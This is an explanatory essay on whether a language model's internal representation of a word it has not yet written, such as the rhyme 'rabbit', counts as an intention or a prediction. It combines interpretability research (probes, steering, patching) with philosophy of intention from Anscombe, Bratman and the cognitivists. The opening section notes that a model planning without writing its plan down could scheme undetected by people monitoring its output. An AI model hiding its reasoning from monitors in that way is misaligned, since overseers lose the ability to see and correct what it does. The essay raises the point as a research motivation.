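# When a Language Model's Representation of an Upcoming Word Counts as an Intention Rather Than a Prediction

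## How a language model carries information about words it has not yet written

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time by computing how probable each possible next piece is. This procedure can start a sentence without an ending already chosen. Yet researchers can sometimes find, in the network's internal state, a word that will appear in the output only several words later. They disagree about what to call such a state. Some call it planning, which suggests something close to a human intention. Others reply that reading off a future word does not show that the model planned it. The question also matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that plans without writing its plan down could engage in scheming that people who monitor its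 output would miss.

The best-known example is a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then examined the internal state at the line break, which the network computes before it produces "His". Components that stand for "rabbit", and others that stand for "habit", were already active there.

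Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team was surprised to find planning, because they had set out to show that the model did not plan. They had guessed that it would write the second line of the couplet word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls that strategy improvisation and reports finding it in a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Given the same first line, Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the components that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step.

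In at least one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a representation of the rhyme word appears before the model writes the line. This representation could be a plan or a forecast. Someone who hears the first line may guess that the second will end in "rabbit", but the guess doesn't affect the line, even if it is right. A poet who has chosen "rabbit" is looking for a way to end the line with it. The model's internal state could resemble the listener's or the poet's, and we can't tell which from the mere fact that it represents "rabbit".

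### How the network produces a word

Language models operate on tokens. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary and may be a whole word or part of one (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Punctuation marks and line breaks are also tokens. Each token has its own position in the network's computation, and in the couplet the trace of "rabbit" appears at the position of the line break, a token unrelated to rabbits.

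The network produces each new token in one run from input to output, called a forward pass. Each token enters as a list of numbers and goes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the list using the surrounding text. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers, and each list holds 5,376 numbers. These intermediate lists are the network's activations, and an internal state is the set of activations at a given layer and token position. A future-word representation is an internal state from which a researcher can read a word that the model has not yet written.

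Information moves between positions through a mechanism called attention. At each layer, the network computes for each token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, giving larger weights to the more relevant ones. In models that generate text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at the line break can draw on "grab it" but not on anything after it, so whatever it contains about "rabbit" must come from the first line and from what the network learned in training.

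Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so the states at those positions stay the same for the rest of the text, and the software does not need to compute them again. It keeps the part of them that attention requires in a cache, and each new forward pass processes only the newest token and draws on the cache for the rest. The cache saves computation and adds no information, but it helps to show how a state at the line break could affect the end of the line. Later passes can use the state directly, through the cache. The state can also change the probabilities for the next word, and that word, once it is part of the text, affects everything after it.

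A forward pass ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has 262,208 entries in Gemma-3. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The sampler, a step outside the network, then chooses the next token by drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and starts the next pass. If G stands for the network and x₁, …, x_T for the tokens so far, the network computes the probabilities p = G(x₁, …, x_T), and the sampler draws the next token from p.

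The sampler's temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Lindsey and colleagues took the most probable token at each step to produce the carrot couplet, so chance played no part in its wording. With a higher temperature, two runs from the same first line can end differently even though the internal state at the line break is the same in both. Anyone who claims that this state settles how the line will end has to explain how the endings can differ.

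### Reading a state and changing it

People can't read a word like "rabbit" directly from the few thousand numbers in a model's internal state, so the standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately on saved states. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies the state h by a table of learned weights W, adds a learned offset b, and converts the result into probabilities over the vocabulary: f(h) = softmax(Wh + b). If the probe then predicts the right word for texts it was not trained on, the word is decodable from the state. The model plays no part in this decoding, because the probe uses states saved from an ordinary run.

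Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied this method to rhyme in three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). They had the models complete 1,200 couplets and saved their internal states. They then trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to identify the rhyme word that the model went on to write, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes inside the second line, even though the latter were closer to the rhyme. Within Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break over the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary prose, the probes lost accuracy with every step ahead. At eight tokens, about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme, they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. Models therefore do not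 seem to routinely represent their next eight words, but verse makes a particular later word unusually predictable from the preceding text.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) recovered later tokens from a single internal state of GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, with more than 48 per cent accuracy at some layers. The method that achieved this transplants the state into a second run of the model, after a specially trained prompt. Simple linear probes did much worse.

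Lindsey and colleagues studied the carrot couplet with a more elaborate method. They trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment, and labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which word to look for. In the resulting diagram, features at the end of "grab it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" feature then activates another at the end of the second line that makes the model more likely to write "rabbit". Both candidate words would appear in a prediction spread over the likely outcomes, and also in the thoughts of a poet who had not yet decided between them.

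The tool also has limits, which its developers acknowledge. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for the coming rhyme in only about half of the poems. Either the tool missed these features in the other poems, or the model does not always represent the rhyme in advance. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

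The main difficulty with probes is that they show only that information is present, and better probes would not change this. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, yet the task requires no planning. Similarly, Ma and Rui observe that if attention copies the sound of "grab it" to the line break, the state there will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it. A probe would detect that information in either case. A flexible enough probe can even reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model.

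Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its internal state through intervention, which means changing the state during a run and observing the output. Millière and Buckner use grammar to illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. A probe may show that a model's states contain the information that the subject of a sentence is plural. If researchers erase that information and the model starts producing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, they have good evidence that the model was using it.

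Researchers intervene on rhyme in several ways. Suppression turns down the components that stand for a word. When Lindsey and colleagues did this to "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Steering adds something to the state. Maar and colleagues take the average state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token while the model is writing. Patching replaces a state. Ma and Rui ran a model on a line that ends in "fright" and on the same line with "fear" in its place, then copied the state at one position from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymes with "fear", the state at that position caused the change. To check that disrupting the state was not enough to produce the new rhyme, they also overwrote the state at the last word of the line with zeros, or with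 a state from a sentence about the weather. The new rhyme hardly ever appeared.

Probing and patching can give different results in the same experiment. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model in each of the three families, but patching that position redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models continued to depend on the last word of the first line. Probing alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break.

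Interventions can mislead because an inserted state may have an effect that the original never had, a possibility that Ma and Rui leave open for their own patches. Suppression is less prone to this problem because it removes something that was already there. But even a flawless intervention would show only that the state is a cause of the ending. That would not distinguish an intention from a prediction, since predictions can also have effects, as when a forecast of rain keeps people away from a beach.

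A representation of a future word must meet some further condition before it deserves comparison with an intention. There are four candidates, ordered from weaker to stronger. The first is counterfactual control, which means that if the represented word had been different, the word finally written would have been different too. The papers on planning test this under the name "forward planning". The second is guidance, which those papers call "backward planning". It requires that "rabbit" shape the choice of the words that lead up to it, such as "starving". The third is directive function, which means that the state has the job of bringing about what it represents. A state could meet the first two conditions without having this job. The fourth is commitment, which would require the state to settle on "rabbit" rather than "habit" and keep to that choice unless there were reason to reconsider,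 even though the sampler draws every word on the way at random.

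## What separates an intention from a prediction

The ideas of directive function and commitment come from the philosophy of action, where philosophers were asking how an intention differs from a prediction long before language models existed. Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She compares "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention, even though both sentences have the same grammar and are about the speaker's near future.

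The same sentence can also express either a prediction or an intention. Someone who says "I am going to fail this exam" is probably estimating her chances. But she may have decided to fail, in which case a friend who assures her that she knows the subject has misunderstood her.

In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The remark expresses the doctor's decision and serves as an order to the nurse. It also gives the patient good information about what is about to happen, even though the doctor did not infer this from evidence such as the nurse's past behaviour. An expression of intention can therefore tell a listener what will happen as well as a forecast can.

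Anscombe calls all such statements about the future "predictions" and those that rest on evidence "estimates". Most people use "prediction" to mean what she calls an estimate. She separates estimates from expressions of intention by how a speaker would justify them. A speaker who is asked why she is going to be sick mentions evidence, such as the oysters she had for lunch, but if she is asked why she is going to take a walk, she says what makes the walk worth taking. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* turns this into a general test: if the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to what someone says she will do, she has expressed an intention.

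This test could be circular. As *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out, it relies on a contrast between evidence and reasons for acting, which Anscombe explains only later in *Intention*. If a reason for acting were just the sort of reason that supports an intention, we would learn nothing from the test. Anscombe tries to avoid this problem by describing which answers the question allows. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts it, so a person can doodle intentionally without any further aim.

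Anscombe also allows that someone can intend one thing and expect the opposite. A smoker may be determined not to smoke at tonight's party but expect to give in, because she gave in at past parties. More often, people expect to do what they intend. Lennertz observes in *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) that a person who says "I will go to the store today" seems to express both an intention to go and a belief that she will. Some philosophers hold that an intention is partly a belief of this kind.

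Anscombe would have begun with what a person physically does rather than with inner states. In a passage that Holton quotes in the lecture notes *Anscombe II*, she says this is the first thing to consider in an inquiry into intention, though others are tempted to leave it until last. She accepts that a man can form an intention but not act on it because he changes his mind or someone prevents him.

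According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), cases of this kind have led most philosophers to treat an intention as a mental state. A minority, including Michael Thompson, think that to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however little progress one has made. If they are right, we shouldn't expect to find an intention in a snapshot of an internal state. But their view doesn't easily fit plans that need no preparation. Someone can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and it is hard to see how she is already on the way to blinking.

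### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's best-known case, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists are identical. If the man's list has "butter" on it but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and changing the word corrects it.

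The same is true if the man's wife wrote his list, although the list is then an order and no longer an expression of his own intention. But if he took the margarine because someone had put it in a butter wrapper, he acted on a false belief, so his mistake is at least partly one of judgment. Anscombe's point is about cases where the only mistake is the mismatch between the list and what he took.

Anscombe's detective records what has already happened, but the point also applies to predictions. A detective who knew the man's habits well enough could write her list before he left home. Both lists would then exist in advance, contain the same words and might be equally accurate. If both said butter and the man bought margarine, the detective would still have to correct her list, and the man would still have to go back to the shop. The difference between the lists appears only when the purchases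 don't match them, so the content, timing and accuracy of a representation don't show whether it is more like the man's list or the detective's.

Many philosophers describe this difference as one of direction of fit. A belief or a prediction has a mind-to-world direction of fit because it ought to match the world, whereas an intention has a world-to-mind direction because the world ought to come to match it. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that Anscombe had no such theory. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, list the assumptions that theories of direction of fit share: there are exactly two directions, a state succeeds when mind and world fit in the direction proper to it, and a state's direction is part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Such theories also tend to treat the two directions as mirror images.

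Direction of fit doesn't distinguish an intention from a desire, since the world ought to match both. Miracchi and Carter trace this problem in the work of Timothy Williamson, who described desire as the mirror image of belief in 2000 but gave that place to intention in 2017. His reason was that practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, starts from beliefs and desires and ends in an intention. A person who wants both to go swimming and to stay in bed intends neither until she settles on one.

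### What direction of fit amounts to

The main difficulty with direction of fit is the word "ought". If a list has "butter" on it and the bag contains margarine, the mismatch alone doesn't determine which of them is wrong. We know which one is wrong in Anscombe's case because we know what shoppers and detectives do with lists. For an unfamiliar inner state, we would need to know what determines whether the state or the world should change. Frost uses the label "no theory" for the views of John Searle and Mark Platts, who leave the "ought" unexplained.

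Michael Smith tries to explain direction of fit by what a state tends to do. On his account, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, whereas a desire for it tends to persist and to make the person bring it about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it when she opens the door and finds none. If she wants milk in the fridge, she still wants it after looking, and she may buy some. An advantage of this account is that we can check it by watching how a state behaves, without first agreeing on what ought to happen.

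But there are counterexamples. A mother may still believe that her son is innocent after seeing proof of his guilt, and a supporter may stop wanting his team to win once he sees that it is losing badly. The word "perceives" is also a problem. If perceiving that there is no milk includes believing it, then Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it only means that there seems to be no milk, then many beliefs survive contrary perceptions. For example, we still believe that a straight stick is straight when it looks bent half under water.

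Smith's account also needs adjusting for the future, because no one can perceive today that tomorrow's walk won't happen. Evidence has to replace perception, and intentions respond to evidence too. If a woman learns that a footpath will be closed all week, she gives up her intention to walk along it, and a neighbour who expected to see her there gives up his prediction. But if the evidence is only that she tends to forget her plans, the neighbour becomes less confident that she will go, while she sets an alarm. To tell an intention from a prediction by how it behaves, we therefore have to look at how it responds to obstacles that the person could still do something about.

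Lloyd Humberstone finds the standard in the person's own further attitudes. Roughly, someone who believes something also has a background intention not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires something has a background intention that it should come about, given that she desires it. This helps with the stubborn mother, because she keeps her belief despite the evidence, but the belief fails by a standard she accepts. However, the account explains direction of fit using intentions, so we can't use it to explain what makes a state an intention. It also seems to require thoughts about one's own mind, which a dog or a baby may not have even if it has beliefs and desires.

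*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that Smith's and Humberstone's accounts face similar objections, and that we should understand the difference between belief and desire in terms of norms. Frost goes further and rejects the idea that the two directions are mirror images. A false belief is a mistaken mental state, but when the shopper buys margarine, the mistake is in the purchase, which is an event, and his intention may be fine. Frost concludes that the counterpart of a belief is an action and that direction of fit is a hopeless idea, though he keeps Anscombe's distinction between mistakes of judgment and mistakes of performance. Miracchi and Carter object to the division for a different reason, arguing that knowledge and action must each meet standards in both directions. For example, an intention to buy butter at a shop that closed last year seems to need correcting,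 because it fits the world badly from the start.

These critics question whether a single relation, reversed, explains the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's, but the difference remains even if they are right. Two things need to be investigated separately: what a state tends to do when it doesn't match the world, and what standard determines which of the two counts as mistaken. Experiments can study the tendencies directly. The standard must come from somewhere, such as the person's own aims or the purpose for which someone designed a device.

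A thermostat's setting and its thermometer reading may both be 20 degrees. If the room cools to 17, the reading falls to 17, but the setting stays at 20 and the heating runs until the room is warm again. The setting tends to bring about the temperature it represents, and its designers made it to do that, so even a simple device can have a directive function. Few people would say that a thermostat intends to warm the room. If it doesn't, an intention must involve more than a directive function.

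### Intentions as plans

The most influential account of what more an intention involves comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. He shifted attention from intentions in the moment, such as reaching suddenly for a falling glass, to intentions that someone forms now and carries out later. These future-directed intentions are the relevant comparison for an internal state that precedes a word by several steps. Bratman identifies them by their roles in a person's thought and conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls them "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where a pro-attitude is any state that favours an action.

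An intention controls conduct, so when the time comes, the person acts on it unless something interferes. A desire is only one influence among others, and even the strongest desire need not involve a commitment to act. But an intention can cause what it represents without the person doing it intentionally. Suppose a man intends to tremble as a signal to his accomplice, and having this intention makes him so nervous that he trembles. His intention caused the trembling, but he didn't tremble intentionally, because the intention never guided his movements. Philosophers call such cases causal deviance, and they disagree about whether anyone can say in general what sort of causation intentional action requires.

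An intention also resists reconsideration. A person who has decided something normally treats the matter as closed unless she learns something relevant. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) sees this tendency to preserve the results of earlier thinking as the main value of intentions. It lets people make decisions while they can think clearly, and it lets others rely on them.

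Most plans are incomplete when people adopt them, so an intention prompts reasoning about means. Someone who intends to go to a bakery still has to work out when to go and how to get there. Under Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence, it is irrational to intend an end and believe that some step is necessary for it without intending that step. A person who doesn't intend the step can still satisfy the requirement by giving up the end.

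Finally, an intention filters out incompatible options. Bridewell points out that a person who has decided to walk to the bakery will buy only what she can carry, and can already plan on a sandwich for the next day. She has to choose between the bakery and anything else that would take up the same hour. Desires don't have to be compatible in this way, since a person can rationally want two things that she can't have together.

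A bakery closes at noon on Saturday. On Friday evening, Mira may want to go there the next day, predict that she will because she goes nearly every week, or intend to go. The table compares how these three attitudes would typically work if she had only one of them.

| Role | Mira wants to go | Mira predicts that she will go | Mira intends to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling conduct | She may go, or a stronger wish to stay in bed may win | The prediction alone gives her no push to go | She sets out on Saturday unless something interferes |
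| Resisting reconsideration | The wish comes and goes with her appetite | She revises the prediction whenever the evidence changes | She doesn't reopen the question without a good reason |
| Prompting reasoning about means | She can enjoy the thought of fresh bread without planning a trip | If the buses stop running, she thinks it less likely that she will go | If the buses stop running, she looks for another way to get there |
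| Filtering out incompatible options | She can also want to go swimming at the same hour | If she decides to swim, she changes her prediction | She turns down the swim or gives up the trip first |

The cancelled bus separates prediction from intention most clearly. If Mira only predicts that she'll arrive, the news makes her lower her estimate, but if she intends to arrive, she looks for a lift. Filtering, in the last row, separates the two less clearly because beliefs also rule out options. If Mira predicts that a delivery will keep her at home until noon, for example, she won't plan to swim at eleven. Filtering better distinguishes intentions from desires.

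Bratman's account also distinguishes an intention from a judgment about which option is best. Davidson had identified an intention with a judgment that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose when neither option is better, as a hungry donkey must choose between two identical bales of hay. If intending to eat one bale meant judging it better than the other, the donkey could not form an intention. If it meant only judging that bale no worse than the other, the donkey could intend to eat each of them, even knowing that it can have only one. Settling on a bale therefore takes more than either judgment.

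It can be reasonable to pursue two incompatible goals at once. Suppose someone joins the online queues for two concerts on the same evening, knowing that the box office will sell her only one ticket. She is trying to get into each concert, and if she gets a ticket for one, she gets it intentionally. Yet by Bratman's standard she can't rationally intend both. He concludes that she intends only to try for each ticket, and that a "guiding desire" directs each attempt. Hugh McCann replied that this adds extra states that are very like intentions. Other philosophers treat consistency as a rule with exceptions, or say that she partly intends each outcome. Whatever we call her attitude, a state can guide a person's behaviour towards an outcome before she has settled on it.

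Another objection is that Bratman's account leaves out many ordinary actions. People often act intentionally on the spur of the moment, without a plan they could keep or reconsider. Bratman accepts that there may be intentional action without an intention in his sense. The roles he assigns to intentions are therefore a demanding standard, and a state that doesn't meet it could still direct behaviour in a simpler way.

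Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, discuss states in the human motor system that seem to represent outcomes, such as grasping an object. Experimenters have separated the outcome from the movement by giving people different tools. People close their hand to grasp something with ordinary pliers and open it to do so with reverse pliers, yet some markers of motor activity correspond to the grasp and not to the hand movement. This shows that the activity carries information about the outcome. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that a representation must also guide processing, and they argue that this activity does. A hand reaching for a mug takes on the mug's shape on the way, and the motor system corrects errors by predicting how the movement will go.

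A motor representation represents an outcome and helps cause it in a way that normally makes it happen. Butterfill and Sinigaglia nevertheless deny that it is an intention, because it can't serve as a premise or a conclusion in practical reasoning. An intention's content has the form of a statement, which can combine with other statements in an argument, but a motor representation has a different format. They compare this to the difference between a route drawn on a map and the same route in written instructions. The disagreement is partly about words, since Bridewell describes a theory by Elisabeth Pacherie that calls the lowest level of control "motor intentions". Under either name, the distinction is useful because a state can guide behaviour in detail without being available for reasoning about what to do.

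### Questions to ask of an inner state

These distinctions let us put the four conditions as questions about any inner state, whether it belongs to a person, an animal or a machine, and they add a fifth question, about reasoning:

- **Counterfactual control:** Would the outcome have been different if the state had represented something else? Changing the detective's advance list would not change what the man buys, unless he saw the list.
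- **Guidance:** Does the state shape the steps that lead to the outcome, and do those steps change when the usual way is blocked? The intention of the man who meant to signal by trembling caused his trembling without guiding it.
- **Directive function:** When the state and the outcome disagree, which of them is mistaken, and what makes that so? A tendency to bring the outcome about is evidence of a directive function, but it doesn't by itself supply the standard.
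- **Commitment:** Does the state exclude incompatible options, and does it last until there is reason to reconsider? The woman in two ticket queues has not settled on either concert, though she is pursuing both.
- **Use in reasoning:** Can the state combine with beliefs and other plans to produce new decisions about means? Motor representations guide movement without doing this, according to Butterfill and Sinigaglia.

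## Whether an intention can itself be a kind of prediction

If we ask whether the "rabbit" at the line break is an intention or a prediction, we assume that it can't be both. The example of Mira seemed to support this assumption, because the news about the buses affected her prediction and her intention differently. But some philosophers hold that Mira's intention is itself a belief that she will go to the bakery. They think this belief differs from an ordinary forecast in what it is based on and what it does. If they are right, showing that a model's state is a prediction doesn't rule out that it is also an intention.

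In its weaker form, cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler's *Intending is Believing* defends the stronger form, in which the intention is nothing more than a belief that rests on practical reasoning.

### The argument from knowing what one will do

A friend phones Mira on Friday evening and asks where she will be at eleven the next day. Mira has decided to go to the bakery, so she says "At the bakery", and she doesn't need to consult her record of past Saturdays. Anscombe called the knowledge that people have of their own actions "knowledge without observation", and she meant to exclude inference from evidence as well as looking. This knowledge gives cognitivists their main argument:

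1. Someone who intends to do something can normally know that she will do it.
2. If she knows that she will do it, she believes that she will.
3. She doesn't reach this belief as an onlooker would, by gathering evidence about herself.
4. The best explanation is that she forms the belief in making up her mind, so the belief is at least part of the intention.

Paul Grice accepted the link between intention and belief but not the third step. In "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971), he observed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it", as we would expect if an intention brings a belief with it. But he thought that people infer what they will do from the state of their own will and their knowledge of their abilities. On his account, Mira's will is set on the bakery, and that state contains no belief about Saturday. She is aware of the state, knows that she can get to the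 bakery, and concludes that she will.

Donald Davidson doubted that Grice's odd sentence shows anything about intention. He suggested that a person may have to believe "I will do it" in order to say it properly, in which case the belief comes from the saying rather than the intention. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that this leaves people with no obvious way to express an intention, because "I will do it" is how they normally express one. They add that "I intend to go to the party" often signals some doubt, just as "I believe it's raining" does, whereas someone who has made up her mind says "I'm going".

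Marušić and Schwenkler also describe Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding because she hopes to share a hotel room with him. Daniel thinks about the cost, whether he would enjoy the day and whether he owes it to the couple to attend. None of this is evidence about how often he goes to weddings, yet once he has decided, he can answer his friend's factual question. They explain this by saying that deciding to go and coming to believe that he will go are the same thing. They concede that a quick inference of Grice's kind would also explain it, and claim only that their explanation is simpler.

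Cognitivism would also explain some of the roles that Bratman gives to intentions. People plan around what they intend in much the same way as they plan around what they believe. If Mira can't rationally intend both to swim and to go to the bakery at the same hour, the reason may be that she would have to believe something impossible. Cognitivism has more trouble explaining why someone who intends an end should also intend the necessary means. Suppose a man intends to bake bread and believes that he must buy flour first, but doesn't believe that he will buy any. On the cognitivist view, his beliefs are inconsistent, and he could fix them by predicting that he will buy flour. But Bratman objected that we expect him to intend to buy it, not just to predict that he will.

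### Which beliefs could be intentions

Mira may also believe that she will catch a cold this winter, but she doesn't intend to. Cognitivists therefore have to say which beliefs about one's own future are intentions. Adding a desire isn't enough, because the belief and the desire might be unrelated. A better proposal is that the person believes she will act because she wants to. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the desire would then produce the action, and the belief would only predict it. The belief would be like the detective's list, which records the shopper's purchases without guiding them.

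Gilbert Harman's "Practical Reasoning" (1976) defines an intention by the belief's origin, as a conclusion of practical reasoning. This seems to leave out spontaneous intentions. Harman later defined an intention by its effects instead, as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate action through practical thought. Kieran Setiya has defended a similar view. Marušić and Schwenkler return to the belief's origin but don't require conscious deliberation. For them it is enough that the question "Why?", in Anscombe's sense, applies to the belief, even if the answer is "For no reason".

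They can then explain how an intention differs from a belief about a side effect. If Petra decides to fly to Paris, she may believe both that she will be in Paris and that her flight will add to global warming. She holds the first belief because she finds the trip worthwhile and the second because she has evidence about aeroplanes. Only the first is an intention, although she may be equally certain of both.

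J. David Velleman gives the fullest account of how a belief could produce an action. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he defines intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", and he adds that they must represent themselves as such. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this with Tamsin, who is somewhat motivated both to go to bed and to stay up reading. According to Velleman, Tamsin also has a standing desire to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. If she expects to stay up, staying up satisfies this desire too, which may be enough to make her do it. If she had expected to go to bed, the same desire would have led her to do that instead.

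Defining intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs would count too many beliefs as intentions. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an insomniac whose belief that he won't fall asleep keeps him awake, and who realises this. He doesn't intend to stay awake, because he has the belief in spite of its effect. Calling the belief an intention is much more plausible if he has it because he wants to stay awake. This is why Velleman includes the desire in his definition.

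Bratman also raised what he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general desire to do what they expect to do, a man who expects to trip over a step should feel some pull towards tripping. Velleman's definition keeps this expectation from counting as an intention, since the man doesn't want to trip, but his theory still implies a pull that few people would recognise in themselves. Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the whole person, but this aim seems to raise the same difficulty.

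### Intending what one doubts

The other main objection to cognitivism is that people intend things they don't believe they will do. Davidson imagined a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, without knowing whether he is pressing hard enough to mark the last sheet. If all ten turn out legible, he intended to make ten copies and did so intentionally, even though he didn't believe he was succeeding.

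Harman and Velleman reply that someone in this position intends only to try. But if the tenth sheet comes out blank, the man has tried as hard as he meant to and still hasn't done what he intended. Others reply that he does know he is making ten copies, just as someone can be crossing a road even though a car may stop her halfway. If the last copy is faint, he can go over the writing again. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter offer a new example that places more emphasis on the agent's control over what he does, and conclude that acting intentionally doesn't require knowing that one is doing so. This conclusion counts against the strongest claims about self-knowledge, but a cognitivist who requires only belief could accept it.

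In Bratman's example, he intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he may ride home on autopilot. It doesn't help to say he intends only to try, because if he forgets the bookshop he won't even try. Nor can we say he is already stopping there, since the plan is for later.

Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop but may forget. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that his intention to stop and his belief that he will are partial in the same way. They distinguish two kinds of doubt. A woman who says she intends to go to a party but may end up watching television has not fully made up her mind, so both her intention and her belief are weak. Petra, in another example, is fully resolved to fly to Paris but worried about a strike. She intends to fly if there is no strike, and she fully believes that she will fly if there is no strike. Marušić and Schwenkler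 treat forgetting in the same way as the strike, so Bratman intends to stop at the bookshop if he remembers, and he believes that he will stop there if he remembers.

The problem with this reply is that the more conditions the belief includes, the less informative it is about the future. At the limit, Bratman believes only that he will stop at the bookshop unless something goes wrong. That belief doesn't much help a friend who is deciding whether to meet him there and wants to know how likely he is to come.

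Setiya suggests a weaker requirement, that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise have been. He considers a man recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic. The man can't tell whether his hand is closing, but he is more confident that it is than he would be if he hadn't tried. The determined smoker who expects to give in at the party can also meet this requirement, if she was nearly certain she would give in and her resolution has made her less so. This version of cognitivism is the easiest to defend against examples of doubt, but it makes the belief much less distinctive, since many kinds of news can raise a person's confidence about what she will do.

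### The charge of wishful thinking

Mira's reasons for going to the bakery are that the bread is good and she has none left. Neither is evidence that she will go. If deciding to go means coming to believe that she will, she seems to believe something about the future because she wants it to be true. Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". Davidson thought the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief was that people's reasons for intending to act are usually quite different from their reasons for believing they will act.

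Harman and Velleman answer that the evidence comes with the belief. Once Mira has decided to go, she knows that she has decided and that she usually acts on her decisions, so she has good evidence that she will go. Velleman develops this using Anscombe's example of a doctor and a nurse. He claims that the doctor may predict that the nurse will take the patient to the operating theatre, even if he has conclusive evidence that the nurse will take the patient elsewhere, because the nurse would do it if he said so. The doctor has what Velleman calls "epistemic freedom", meaning that he could assert any one of several incompatible things without risk of being wrong.

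Fernandes objects that this shows only that such a belief is justified once someone has it, not that forming it is justified. In an example from Rae Langton, given in Holton's notes, someone tells you that a box contains a card of whatever colour you believe it to be. If you come to believe that the card is red, you will be right. But you have no basis for choosing red over blue, and it is doubtful that you could form either belief. Fernandes concludes that accounts like Velleman's depend on an unexplained ability to believe things at will.

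Marušić and Schwenkler deny that intentions are leaps of faith. On their account, Mira asks whether going is worthwhile, not whether it would be useful to believe that she will go. Since going is up to her, there is no independent fact about Saturday for her belief to match. Setiya argues that people may form beliefs about their own actions without prior evidence when they know how to perform those actions, because their skill then explains why the beliefs come true. Both replies capture a real difference between Mira and the person with the box, who can do nothing to turn the card red except believe that it is red. But both also imply, as the critics hold, that a belief isn't reasonable merely because it would make itself true. It also matters how the belief would do so and whether the person controls the outcome.

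We could avoid the charge by separating the decision from the belief. Fernandes favours accounts, based on the work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, in which a person deliberating seems free partly because she doesn't yet know what she will choose. Her decision then implies a belief about what she will do, but the decision is not itself that belief. Cognitivism is therefore not the only way to explain why people can usually say what they are about to do, and it remains disputed.

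### Movement as the fulfilment of a prediction

Cognitivists usually discuss beliefs that people can put into words. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference applies a similar idea to bodily movement. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals that the senses will deliver and reduces the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual signals. It can do this by changing the prediction, as when someone realises that the snake on the path is a branch, or by moving the body, which changes the signals.

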